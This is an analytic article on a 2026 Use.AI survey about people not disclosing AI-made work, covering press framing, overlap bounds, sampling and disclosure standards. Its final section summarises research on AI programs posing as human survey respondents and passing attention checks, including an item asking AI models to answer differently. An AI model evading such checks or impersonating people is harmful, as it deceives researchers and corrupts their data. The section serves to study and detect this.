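# The 2026 Use.AI survey on publishing AI-made work without disclosure

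## What the survey reported and how the press told it

On 30 July 2026 the software company Use.AI released a survey about people who put their own names to work that AI helped them produce. It covered 7,200 adults in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Latin America. Of these, 46% said they would not disclose AI's part in such work, and 54% said other people should disclose it. Technology news sites reported the survey within days, with headlines about "half of adults", or "nearly half", who expect others to disclose their use of AI but would not do so themselves.

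Chatbots such as ChatGPT can write a whole letter, essay or report from a sentence or two of instruction. Readers often cannot tell from the text who or what wrote it, so they rely on the sender to tell them.

In a sample of 7,200, 46% is about 3,300 people and 54% is about 3,900, so each group is roughly 290 people, or four points, away from half. The majority in favour of disclosure is therefore thin. Rounding 46% up to half is a small inaccuracy, and the words the press put around the number changed its meaning much more.

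Both main news accounts treat the two percentages as separate findings, though they add up to 100 and are easy to mistake for the two sides of a single question. Neither reports how the remaining 54% answered the question about their own work. Some presumably said they would disclose, but others may have been unsure or may never use AI.

### The company and its figures

Use.AI sells access to many AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, through a single interface. The company dates its founding to 2025 in Cooperative Agency's *AI is helping people sound better, and harder to tell apart*, a press release about one of its earlier surveys. It has a commercial interest in making AI use look normal, as the technology site The Next Web pointed out in *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, the fullest account of the July survey.

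Besides the two headline figures, Use.AI published three on when people feel entitled to call AI output their own. According to The Next Web, 69% regarded the work as theirs if they had given the instructions and approved the result, and 74% did if they had revised it. And 71% said taking responsibility for the work's accuracy was enough to claim authorship.

These shares add up to far more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to accept more than one ground for ownership. The shares are oddly close together. Revising a draft takes some labour, and approving one may take a minute's reading, yet their shares differ by five points. Slightly more respondents accepted vouching for accuracy, which need not involve changing a word, than accepted instructing and approving. On these figures, most respondents did not think they had to write any of the work to claim it as their own.

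A person can consider a report her own and still mention that a chatbot drafted it. If every respondent answered both questions, then at least 23% (69 minus 46) would call the work theirs after instructing the AI and approving the result, but did not say that they would conceal AI's part in it.

No figures by country or age group have appeared. The Next Web writes that the gap between behaviour and expectation is consistent across ages and geographies, but that sentence follows findings from other surveys, and it is unclear whether the claim is based on Use.AI's data.

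### Disclosure, AI-made work and AI-assisted work

Disclosure here means telling the people who receive a piece of work that AI was used to make it, and to what extent. IBM Research noted in *AI is changing how we work* that organisations with disclosure policies typically don't ask how people used AI or to what extent. Under such a policy, a note reading "produced with AI" would be enough for both a document that a chatbot wrote entirely and one in which it only corrected the punctuation.

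AI-made work differs from AI-assisted work in how much of the content AI produced. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a two-page report on last quarter's sales, reads it, finds nothing wrong and sends it out under her own name. That report is AI-made because an AI system produced most of the content, even though she gave the instructions and approved the result. If she writes the report herself and then asks the chatbot to tidy the grammar, it is AI-assisted.

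The amount of revision can vary widely between these cases. If the manager rewrites a chatbot's draft line by line, it may end up mostly hers, but if she changes only the title and two adjectives, it is still the chatbot's work. The 74% figure falls somewhere in this range because it concerns revised material, and neither news account gives the amount of revision Use.AI had in mind.

People have reason to treat AI-assisted and AI-generated work differently. Use.AI announced in June 2026, in Cooperative Agency's *People are starting to fear sounding like AI*, that in an earlier survey of 12,657 people in the same four regions, 62% said using AI for editing, brainstorming or research should count as normal digital literacy. Someone who agrees may see no more need to mention AI editing than to mention a spellchecker, but may still think it wrong to pass off a chatbot's essay as their own. The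 design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group writes in *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026) that people's reactions to learning that AI helped create something vary with the context and with the nature and degree of the AI use. A percentage for "would not disclose" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of work respondents had in mind.

### Two accounts of the same questions

The coverage differs on how much of the work AI did. The headline at TechRadar, a consumer-technology site, begins *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* and adds that they would do so without telling anyone. In the body of the article, however, 46% would keep AI "involvement" in their work secret, which could mean anything from a full draft to a suggested synonym. The Next Web likewise opens with people who would publish "AI-generated work", but gives the figure for respondents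 who would not reveal that AI "played a role" in work under their own name.

| Figure | The Next Web | TechRadar |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | Would not reveal that AI played a role in work under their own name | Would keep AI involvement quiet; in the headline, would publish work created mainly by AI |
| 54% | Other people should disclose AI use for equivalent tasks | AI-based work should carry a clear mark; in the headline, other people should disclose |
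| 69% | The work belongs to them if they gave the instructions and approved the final version | They can present it as their own on the same conditions; further down, if they produced the prompt |
| 74% | The work belongs to them if they revised it | Not reported |
| 71% | Taking responsibility for accuracy is enough to claim authorship | Not reported |

The same people would probably answer differently depending on whether the survey asked about work in which AI "played a role" or work "created mainly by AI". Almost anyone willing to stay silent about a report that a chatbot wrote would also stay silent about a grammar check, but many people who would never think of mentioning a grammar check might feel obliged to disclose the chatbot's report. So if Use.AI asked whether respondents would reveal that AI played a role, the share who would conceal AI-made work could be well below 46%, and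 nothing published shows how far below. If it asked about work created mainly by AI, 46% is a much more striking result, and the share who would keep quiet about lesser help is probably higher still.

The broader wording seems more likely, though the evidence is thin: both outlets use it when they report the number, and the narrower wording appears only in a headline and an opening line. The survey's ownership questions were about AI-generated material, so a respondent who had just answered them might well have had a chatbot's draft in mind when answering the disclosure question.

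Other words in the headlines also shift the meaning. "Publish" suggests an article or a book, but TechRadar reports that attitudes differed between settings such as private emails and school or professional reports, which suggests that Use.AI was considering a much wider range of work (the article gives no percentages for each setting). "Hide", in The Next Web's headline, suggests active concealment, but respondents had said only that they would not reveal something. A person who sends an email without mentioning that a chatbot polished it has left something out, but whether she has hidden it depends on whether the recipient had reason to expect to be told.

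The 54% figure has a similar problem. The Next Web reports it as a view about what other people should do when they use AI for equivalent tasks. The body of TechRadar's story reports it as a view that AI work in general should be clearly marked. Someone could reasonably answer these two questions differently.

In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults whether they favoured or opposed "requiring clear labels when content has been generated or heavily modified by AI". It published the survey as *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*. The question was about content and did not mention colleagues or classmates. Someone could favour labels while thinking of faked photographs of politicians, and could expect a social media platform or an advertiser to attach the labels. The same person might think it absurd to demand a label on a co-worker's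 meeting notes. Verasight's question also excluded light editing by specifying "heavily modified", while neither account of the Use.AI survey mentions any threshold.

A question about what other people should do is about individuals' duties, so it can fairly be compared with the question about one's own work if the tasks really were equivalent, as The Next Web reports. The labelling question is less comparable, because a general rule that AI work should be labelled covers the respondent's own work too. A person who supports the rule but would not follow it is failing to meet a standard that she accepts for herself. That may deserve criticism, but it is not quite the same as holding others to a standard from which she exempts herself. The coverage's claim of a double standard therefore depends on The Next Web's version of the question. It also depends on the same people having given both answers,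 and neither outlet reports how many did.

Press accounts of the ownership figure also varied. The Next Web reported that the 69% said the work "belongs to them". TechRadar reported that they believe they can present AI-generated material as their own work, which is a claim about how to behave towards an audience and is close to non-disclosure. Later in its story, TechRadar requires only that respondents produced the prompt and omits the condition that they approved the final version.

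The account changed further as it was retold. By 3 August the consultancy Renascence had published *AI Transparency Double Standard* (2026), a short briefing based on TechRadar's report. The briefing turns the 46% into "roughly half", describes the work as predominantly AI-generated throughout, and attributes both views to "the same respondents". It adds that people were particularly unwilling to disclose when they had put effort into the prompt or refining the result. Neither The Next Web nor TechRadar reports this finding. Renascence may have been guessing at how the ownership figures and the 46% fit together.

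The questionnaire would settle most of this, but searches in English, Spanish and French found neither it nor the original release of 30 July. The release alone might not help much. Use.AI's June announcement gives percentages within a commentary on online suspicion of AI, without quoting any questions or explaining how the company found its respondents. According to The Next Web, the July release didn't explain its sampling method either.

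### Herasymov's reading

TechRadar quotes Use.AI's managing director, Ihor Herasymov, interpreting the results: "AI is separating the production of work from the ownership of it." He thinks people are increasingly ready to direct the process, approve the result and take the credit, but have "no shared standard" for when to let an audience see AI's part. TechRadar uses the phrase "authorship by direction" for this way of working, in which an AI system writes the first draft and a person revises and claims it. The Next Web paraphrases Herasymov as saying that people already see themselves as authors when they guide AI.

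The ownership figures fit the part about credit reasonably well, at least as a description of what respondents said. But "increasingly" describes a trend, and neither account cites an earlier survey with the same questions. The reading also suits a company whose customers direct AI models for a living or for convenience, and would rather be authors than people who had a machine do the work.

Herasymov's remark about standards is milder than the headlines. He describes a public with no agreed rule on when to mention AI, and such a public would likely give two results this close to an even split. He doesn't accuse anyone of hypocrisy in either news story. People who disagree about disclosure could produce the 46% and 54% results even if each person applied their own rule consistently, to themselves and to others.

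## Whether the same people hold both views

Because 46% and 54% add up to 100%, the respondents who would keep quiet about AI in their own work could be entirely different people from those who want others to disclose it. In that case, none of the respondents would have a double standard.

TechRadar and The Next Web report only the percentage of all respondents who gave each answer, but their headlines are about people who gave two particular answers together. According to TechRadar's, half of adults would not disclose AI use "despite believing other people should do just that". The Next Web concludes that people overwhelmingly want AI use disclosed, "just not by them". The reported percentages put only very wide limits on the share of respondents who gave both answers.

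### How far the two groups can overlap

If a fraction A of the sample gave one answer and a fraction B gave the other, the fraction who gave both lies between max(0, A + B − 1) and min(A, B). It can't be larger than the smaller of A and B because everyone who gave both answers belongs to each group. If A and B add up to more than 1, the groups must overlap by at least the excess, A + B − 1.

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Narrowing the range to a single figure requires an extra assumption, such as that the two answers are independent. Zhang and Chambers (2018) warn in *Minimal inference from incomplete 2x2-tables* that such assumptions are often contentious.

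In the Use.AI survey, the share of people who hold both views could be anywhere from zero (0.46 + 0.54 − 1) to 46%, or 3,312 people. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be 0.46 × 0.54, or about 25% (some 1,790 people). Rounding could raise the minimum only slightly, to just under 1%, if the exact figures were just under 46.5% and 54.5%.

| Combination of answers | Smallest overlap | Unrelated answers | Largest overlap |
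|---|---|---|---|
| Would not disclose own use, and others should disclose | 0% | 25% | 46% |
| Would not disclose own use, and did not say others should | 46% | 21% | 0% |
| Did not say they would conceal own use, and others should disclose | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| Did not say they would conceal own use, and did not say others should disclose | 0% | 25% | 46% |

Every column fits the published 46% and 54% equally well. Sometimes knowing the subject is enough to choose between them. Marsal, Ferreira-González and colleagues (2018), in *Bin-CE*, give examples from clinical trials, where researchers often count patients who had any of several outcomes. Every cardiovascular death is also a death from any cause, so the two overlap as much as they can. They treat strokes caused by a blockage and strokes caused by bleeding as mutually exclusive, so their overlap is zero.

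No simple rule connects the two opinions about disclosure, but the largest possible overlap is still very hard to believe. It would mean that 85% of the people who want others to disclose (46 out of every 54) would conceal their own use. It would also mean that none of the 46% who did not ask others to disclose said they would conceal their own use, although they are the people least bothered when others do.

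The overlap would exceed 25% only if people who want others to disclose were more likely than everyone else to hide their own use. The reverse seems more plausible, since someone who thinks disclosure matters will probably be more willing to disclose. That would put the overlap below 25%, though this is a guess about people and doesn't follow from the survey. An overlap of zero is also implausible, since some experiments find that people judge others' AI use more strictly than their own.

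Figures for separate groups of respondents could narrow the range, but Use.AI has not published them. Suppose Use.AI split its sample into two equal halves by region and found that in one half, 60% would hide their own use and 60% want others to disclose, while in the other half the figures were 32% and 48%. The overall totals would still be 46% and 54%, but at least 20% of the first half would have to hold both views. This would raise the minimum for the whole sample from zero to 10%.

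Researchers who study elections have to work this way. They may want to know how people who backed one party in the first of two elections voted in the second, but the secret ballot leaves them with only the totals for each polling station, as *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference* (2025) explains. The bounds that the sociologists Duncan and Davis published in 1953 need no assumptions about the voters but generally give wide ranges, according to *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018). If Use.AI put both questions to the same people, though, it can count those who gave both answers. If it put them to different people, as pollsters sometimes do to keep one answer from influencing another, it has no joint result to publish and the survey doesn't support the headlines.

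### No gap in the totals

The survey's totals don't show the gap The Next Web describes between what people expect of others and what they do themselves. Of all respondents, 54% want others to disclose their use of AI, and 54% did not say they would hide their own. If everyone answered yes or no, the share who would disclose their own use is the same as the share who want others to.

The 46% and 54% figures seem to show a gap because one is a share for concealment and the other a share for disclosure. When both are expressed as shares for disclosure, they are equal. With yes-or-no answers, this means that for each person who demands disclosure from others but avoids it, there must be another who would disclose but doesn't demand it from anyone else. The first and last rows of the table therefore match in every column. If nearly half of adults had a double standard, nearly half would also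 be stricter with themselves than with others, a group no headline mentioned.

Different totals could have supported the press's claim. If 80% of respondents had wanted others to disclose their AI use and 46% had still hidden their own, at least 26% would have had to hold both views.

A similar question came up earlier in research on taxes. Surveys kept finding that the public wanted more government spending and lower taxes, which looked like a wish for something for nothing. Welch (1985), in *The "more for less" paradox*, examined the answers of over 900 people in a statewide random sample and found that this wish was less common than a simple comparison of the two sets of preferences suggested. The study also found moderate support for a more sensible explanation, that some people who wanted more spending were willing to fund it by moving money from elsewhere in the budget or raising revenue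 other than taxes.

Use.AI had drawn the same inference a month earlier. In its June release, issued through Cooperative Agency, it compared the 62% who accepted AI editing and similar help with the 35% who would think less of someone over AI help that was "not clearly disclosed". It concluded that people were learning to "accept AI in principle and distrust it in practice". The two shares add up to 97%, so it is possible that no respondent gave both answers. Anyone who did could still be consistent, since it is reasonable to accept AI editing and dislike concealment.

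### What undecided answers would change

The 54% who did not say they would conceal their own use could include people who did not commit to disclosing it either. If people who answered "it depends" or "don't know" made up 20 of those 54 percentage points, only 34% of respondents would have committed to disclosing. Since 54% want others to disclose, at least 20% of respondents would then want others to do something they had not promised to do themselves. The range for the press's actual claim would stay at 0% to 46%, because it depends only on the two published shares.

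Those undecided people don't necessarily have a double standard. If the question about others didn't offer "it depends", some may have said yes to it with the same exceptions in mind for everybody.

"It depends" is a common view among people who have thought about disclosure in detail. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, almost exactly the middle. The average rating was closest to "sometimes" for 13 tasks and closest to "always" for none.

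Opinions in this survey varied a lot, and an average in the middle can come from people who disagree sharply. But each participant also rated the tasks under different levels of human involvement, and participants considered disclosure less necessary when the researcher did most of the work and checked the AI's output closely. So the same person can want disclosure in one case and not in another without favouritism. Participants were recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, and computer scientists may be unusually familiar with disclosure rules.

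Making such people answer yes or no can change a total substantially. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers and their clients, found that 39% of the workers it classified (16 people) would disclose AI use only if a client asked, while 7% (3 people) would not disclose it at all. On a yes-or-no question, the share of non-disclosers could therefore be anywhere between 7% and 46%, depending on how the first group interpreted the question. Both groups are very small, and the match with Use.AI's 46% is a coincidence.

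In the freelance study, about 26% of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used AI, while about 9% of workers said they would. The clients and workers are different people with different interests, so this gap is not evidence that anyone applies one rule to themselves and another to others.

### Ownership and disclosure together

The same arithmetic gives a higher minimum overlap for Use.AI's ownership questions because more people agreed with them. At least 23% of respondents (69 + 54 − 100), or about 1,650 people, must both consider AI-generated work their own if they instructed the AI and approved the result, and want others to disclose AI use. For work they had revised, the minimum is 28%. Rounding could shift these figures by a percentage point.

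*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) also concluded, from people's descriptions of their own AI use, that willingness to disclose does not necessarily accompany pride or a sense of ownership. One respondent said AI had helped clarify their thinking but would be careful about mentioning it, adding, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Another would "absolutely mention" that AI had generated almost all of a piece of work, to avoid taking too much credit.

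At least 15% of respondents (69 + 46 − 100), or more than a thousand people, would both call the work theirs because they instructed the AI and approved the result, and not reveal AI's part in work under their own name. The published figures support this claim, though it is smaller than "half of adults" and involves no double standard.

### A survey that reported a joint result

Uppbeat (2026), a company that supplies music and other assets to video makers, reported that 46% of creators who felt negatively about AI use in other people's work used AI tools in their own. The company called this a contradiction.

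This 46% is a share of the critics, whereas Use.AI's 46% is a share of all respondents. Uppbeat's release doesn't give the critics' share of the whole sample, but it can't be higher than 59.2%, the figure for creators aged 16 to 24, who were the most negative age group. If Uppbeat used the same question for both figures, at most about 27% of all the creators (46% of 59.2%) both disliked AI in others' work and used it themselves.

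Even for those people, "contradiction" may be too strong a word. The 59.2% figure is about "heavy" AI use, and far more of the creators accepted technical assistance such as noise removal and captions (59.4%) than fully AI-generated content (6.7%). A film-maker who cleans up sound with AI but dislikes fully AI-generated videos is being consistent. The finding also concerns use rather than disclosure, and a person who uses AI may disclose it every time.

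*The Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (Beeson, 2026) is based on a survey of 1,792 members of Uppbeat's own community, and the company has a stake in the subject because it sells only human-made assets. The report's result is still more informative than Use.AI's on whether the same people hold both views, because it takes into account the critics' answers about themselves.

### The missing table

Use.AI could settle the matter by publishing a similar number, the percentage of its 54% who would hide their own use. If all the answers were yes or no, that number would be enough to calculate how many people gave each combination of answers. If there was a third option such as "it depends", the company would need to publish the full table below, with both questions referring to the same kind of work. Only two of the table's entries are public so far, apart from the 100%. The headlines were about the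 cell marked "double standard".

| Own work | Others should disclose | Others need not disclose | Unsure or it depends | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would disclose | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Would not disclose | ? (double standard) | ? | ? | 46% |
| Unsure, it depends or never uses AI | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| All respondents | 54% | ? | ? | 100% |

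## Who was surveyed and how far the answers can be trusted

Even a complete table would describe only the 7,200 people who answered. Use.AI has not said how it found them, so readers can't tell how well they represent all adults in the four regions.

### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. American pollsters often draw home addresses at random from the postal service's list and write to the people who live there. Because people are invited at random, statisticians can calculate how much the result is likely to differ from the true figure for the population.

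For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.46 and n = 7,200, it comes to 0.0115, or about 1.2 percentage points. If Use.AI had drawn its respondents this way and everyone had answered, the true figure would probably lie between 44.8% and 47.2%, and a result of 54% would be strong evidence of a true majority.

The margin of error formula accounts only for random sampling error. A larger sample reduces the margin but doesn't correct for the kinds of people the pollster never reaches. A survey that put the same question to 7,200 visitors at a software fair could also report a margin of 1.2 points.

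Many online surveys use opt-in panels, whose members signed themselves up, often for small rewards. Nobody knows the chance that a given adult would join one. Pollsters try to correct the resulting imbalances by weighting, or counting some people's answers more than others'. If women are 40% of a sample but 50% of the population, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's 0.83 times. This works only for characteristics that the pollster has measured and has reliable population figures for. If panel members use AI more than other people of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those characteristics won't remove the surplus of AI users.

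Weighting also makes estimates less precise. YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) surveyed 1,147 American citizens from the polling company's opt-in panel. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for a sample that size, but YouGov reports 4.2 after adjusting for its weights, which counted some answers as almost seven people's and others as about a twentieth of one person's. If Use.AI's weights varied as much, its margin of error would rise from 1.2 points to 1.7.

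Relying on volunteers can cause much larger errors. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 American adults, then compared the answers with government data on 28 subjects such as voting, health and work. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. The opt-in samples' average error was about four times the 1.4-point margin that the formula gives for 5,000 people. Among adults under 30, it was 11.2 points on the subjects for which Pew had figures by age.

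If Use.AI's 46% is off by up to 5.8 points in either direction, the true figure is between about 40% and 52%. This range is only a rough guide, because Pew tested facts about Americans, while Use.AI asked for opinions in four regions.

Random selection also has problems, because most people ignore the invitation. In a 2026 survey with 5,119 respondents, Pew Research Center reported a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. All three probability panels in the 2021 test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the actual figure. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that pollsters should stop using random selection as a shortcut for judging accuracy. Both work for Verasight, which sells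 both random-sample and opt-in surveys, but response rates are in fact low. If Use.AI used an opt-in sample, that alone would not be a reason to dismiss its survey, but the rest of the method would matter more.

### What a pollster should publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, lists twelve things that researchers should make public along with their results. AAPOR expects all survey researchers, members or not, to follow the *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which contains the list. Under the guidance in AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, written for the 2021 version of the code, a company that hires a pollster and releases the results itself is responsible for disclosure.

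The table compares the list with what TechRadar and The Next Web reported about the July survey.

| AAPOR's item | July survey |
|---|---|
| Type of research | A survey |
| Sponsor and whoever did the fieldwork | Use.AI released it; nothing on who collected the answers |
| Exact questions and answer options | Missing |
| Population | Adults in four regions; no list of countries |
| How the pollster recruited the sample, and whether at random | Missing |
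| Method of interviewing and languages | Missing |
| Dates of the interviews | Missing; only the release date is known |
| Number of responses and their precision | 7,200 in total; nothing by region or on precision |
| Weighting | Missing |
| Checks on the quality of answers | Missing |
| Statement of limitations | Missing |
| Any use of AI to collect or process answers | Missing |

According to The Next Web, the press release gave no margin of error. It may include some other details of this kind, which news stories often leave out.

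The lack of a margin of error may not be a fault. AAPOR wants pollsters with opt-in samples to give a measure of precision only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it. Otherwise, they should say that the sample was not random and that they are giving no such measure, and explain how this may affect conclusions about the population. If Use.AI had published "±1.2 points" for a panel of volunteers without a model to justify it, readers would have had less reason to trust the survey, even though it would have looked more reliable.

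The missing details also affect what the overall 46% means. If Use.AI interviewed 1,800 people in each of the four regions and pooled their answers without weighting them by population, a British respondent would count as much as one from the European Union, which has several times as many people. The 46% would then be an average of the four regional figures and could differ from the share among all adults in those regions.

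Publishing a survey's method takes little space. Ipsos (2026) published the questionnaire for a survey on AI use, along with its dates (3 to 6 March), number of interviews (2,021) and margin of error (2.2 points). Epoch AI, the research group behind that survey, ran another with Ipsos in July. In a few short paragraphs, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) names the panel, explains that its members were recruited through randomly chosen addresses, and notes that the researchers removed three invalid responses. The questionnaire and data files are online.

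Use.AI's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the same details, but it is not evidence that the figures are wrong. The company has also published results that reflect badly on its product. In one of its June surveys, 58% of respondents said AI-assisted content was getting easier to recognise because different people sound alike when they use it, and 54% said widespread AI use could make people think more similarly. Negative findings also attract reporters, but a company that wanted only to make AI writing look good would probably have left those questions out.

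### Comparing Use.AI's respondents with other people

The same June survey, of about 6,300 adults, offers a way to check who answers Use.AI's questions. In it, 71% said they regularly used AI to help write messages, emails, documents or other content. YouGov has asked Americans about this twice. In August 2025, 60% said they never used AI tools to help them write, and 12% did so at least weekly. By 2026 those figures had moved to 51% and 17%, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*

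The two companies surveyed different people and asked different questions. YouGov surveyed Americans, and Use.AI's announcement doesn't give the countries for this survey. In 2025 YouGov offered a scale from "daily" to "never", whereas Use.AI used the word "regularly", which could mean every morning or every few months. Use.AI's description also mentions messages and emails, which might remind people of small uses they would otherwise forget.

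Wording can't easily explain the whole gap. Even if "regularly" covered everyone in YouGov's 2026 survey who did not answer "never", including people who rarely use AI to write and those who were unsure, the total would be only 49%, 22 points below Use.AI's figure. If "regularly" meant at least weekly, the gap would be 54 points.

Geography alone doesn't seem to explain why 71% of Use.AI's sample were regular users either. If Americans made up a quarter of the sample and 49% of them were regular users, the average for everyone else would have to be 78%. With the weekly figure of 17% for Americans, it would have to be 89%. Britain looks unlikely to reach those levels, since YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports in its headline that half of Britons use AI every week, counting use for any purpose.

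YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so its figures need checking too. In the summer of 2025, 37% of its respondents said they used AI to write at least rarely, which fits reasonably well with other surveys from that time. In AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 34% of American adults had ever used AI to write emails. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found 42% using it to create "communication content", a broader category that included generating ideas and summarising. AI use has grown since then, but the share of Americans who use it for any personal purpose is 68% in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which is still lower than Use.AI's figure for regular writing alone.

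The most likely explanation is that Use.AI's June sample contained a far higher share of AI users than the general public does. This could happen without any deception. EMI, a firm that supplies survey respondents, found that the share of people using ChatGPT ranged from 26% to 55% depending on the panel. EMI sells blends of several panels, so it has an interest in showing that single panels differ, but the 29-point spread is larger than the smaller of the two gaps with YouGov.

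The invitation can also attract AI users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited people online with the title "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", and notes that this may have attracted those who already knew and liked the subject. If Use.AI put its own name or topic on the invitation, or surveyed its customers, the effect could be stronger.

The company's other June survey, of 12,657 people, is harder to check because the announcement doesn't say how many of them used AI. It reports that 46% worried about others mistaking their writing for AI's, and that 39% had changed how they write to avoid this. People who never use a chatbot could also give those answers. Use.AI published no figure for AI use in the July survey either, so the evidence that AI users were overrepresented applies to that survey only if the company found its respondents in a similar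 way.

### How a surplus of AI users could change the 46%

Having too many AI users in a sample skews the results only if they answer differently from other people. The error equals the excess share of AI users multiplied by the difference between the two groups' answers.

As an invented example, suppose 71% of the July sample used AI to write, as in June, but only 49% of the population did. Suppose also that 55% of users and 24% of non-users said they would not disclose. The sample would then show 46% who would not disclose (0.71 × 55 + 0.29 × 24), but the population figure would be 39% (0.49 × 55 + 0.51 × 24). The extra AI users in the sample would have added about seven points.

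The error could also go the other way. People who avoid AI may see using it as more shameful and be more inclined to hide it. If 42% of users and 56% of non-users would conceal it, the sample figure would again be 46%, but the population figure would be 49%.

| Share who use AI to write | 55% of users and 24% of non-users would conceal | 42% of users and 56% of non-users would conceal |
|---|---|---|
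| 71% (as in Use.AI's June survey) | 46% | 46% |
| 49% (everyone but YouGov's "never") | 39% | 49% |
| 17% (YouGov's weekly users) | 29% | 54% |

Only the 71%, 49% and 17% come from real surveys. The first pattern seems somewhat more plausible, because regular users have had more chances to leave AI use undisclosed and find that nobody minded, but this is a guess. With a surplus of 22 points, even a six-point difference between users and non-users would shift the result by more than the 1.2-point margin.

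Use.AI could check this by publishing the answers of users and non-users separately. It could also weight its sample to match outside figures on AI use, although those figures vary by country and go out of date within months.

### What people say they would do

Even a perfect sample would have shown only what people said they would do. For many, the question may have been mostly hypothetical. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 18% of those who used AI to write had edited and sent entire documents or messages it produced, and 8% had sent such texts unedited. That is roughly 7% and 3% of all adults. The figures will have risen since, but in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, AI still rarely did all or nearly all of a task. The highest share was 10%, among people who design computer systems or software.

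If Use.AI asked about work created mainly by AI, most respondents had probably never had to decide whether to disclose such work. Someone who never uses AI might say she wouldn't disclose it because she would have nothing to disclose.

People could easily disclose AI use less often than they predict, because they have to remember to mention it and find a suitable place to do so, whereas saying nothing takes no effort. But someone who plans to say nothing may change her mind if a form has a direct question about AI use and she would have to lie to hide it.

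Some people may also be reluctant to admit that they would hide something, which would make the 46% figure too low. The 54% figure could be too high for a similar reason, because wanting others to be open is the more respectable answer. The size of these effects depends on the wording (it is easier to admit to "not mentioning" AI than to "hiding" it) and on whether people trusted the survey to be anonymous.

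Indirect questioning is the standard remedy for under-reporting. In one version, called randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin before answering. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what an individual yes means, but the total can still be used to estimate the true share. If 73% say yes, about 50 points come from people who got heads and the other 23 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 46%. If hiding AI use were more common than people admit, for example 56%, about 78% would say yes.

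The drawback is a larger margin of error. With 7,200 randomly chosen people, it would grow from 1.2 points to about 2, which would be acceptable for a survey of this size.

In a list experiment, the pollster splits the sample at random and shows one half four harmless statements, such as "I have worked on a Sunday". The other half sees the same four and a fifth, "I have handed in work that AI mostly wrote without saying so". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of people have done it. Because the fifth statement is about past behaviour, this version also avoids relying on a hypothetical question. Neither news account mentions any such method in the July survey.

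### False and AI-generated answers

Some people on opt-in panels click through surveys for the reward without caring what they answer. In Pew's 2021 test, an average of 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Among adults under 30 in the opt-in samples, the average was 15%.

People who agree with every statement could affect these results considerably. Suppose Use.AI asked people to agree or disagree that they would keep quiet about using AI and that others should disclose it, and 8% of respondents agreed with everything. Without them, the 46% would fall to 41% (38 out of 92), and the 54% would fall to 50% (46 out of 92). All of them would also appear to hold both views, which would add eight percentage points to any double standard Use.AI found.

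AI systems can now fill in surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answered questions in the character of an invented person, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents and simple bots. One item instructed humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

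Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that it is much easier for a program to complete one survey than to stay on a panel undetected. A panel company can check identities and devices and watch how an account behaves over many surveys, and Westwood did not test his program against those checks. They also complain that he withheld his code. One of them works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their main objection still seems right, because Westwood showed that an AI respondent could get through a survey but did not show how many do.

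Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. They tested 211 people in person to find checks that humans rarely fail, then ran the best five on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one check ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been humans pasting in text or looking up answers, and most platforms supplied only about a hundred respondents. But the range is wide enough that a pollster's choice of supplier could matter more than its sample size.

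Surveys about AI may be especially vulnerable to fake respondents. Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Responses that failed the checks averaged 2.47, against 1.04 for those that passed. The average on the worst platform was well above the average for people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspect responses. If fake respondents also took a relaxed view of AI in other people's work, they could have distorted Use.AI's results on ownership and disclosure.

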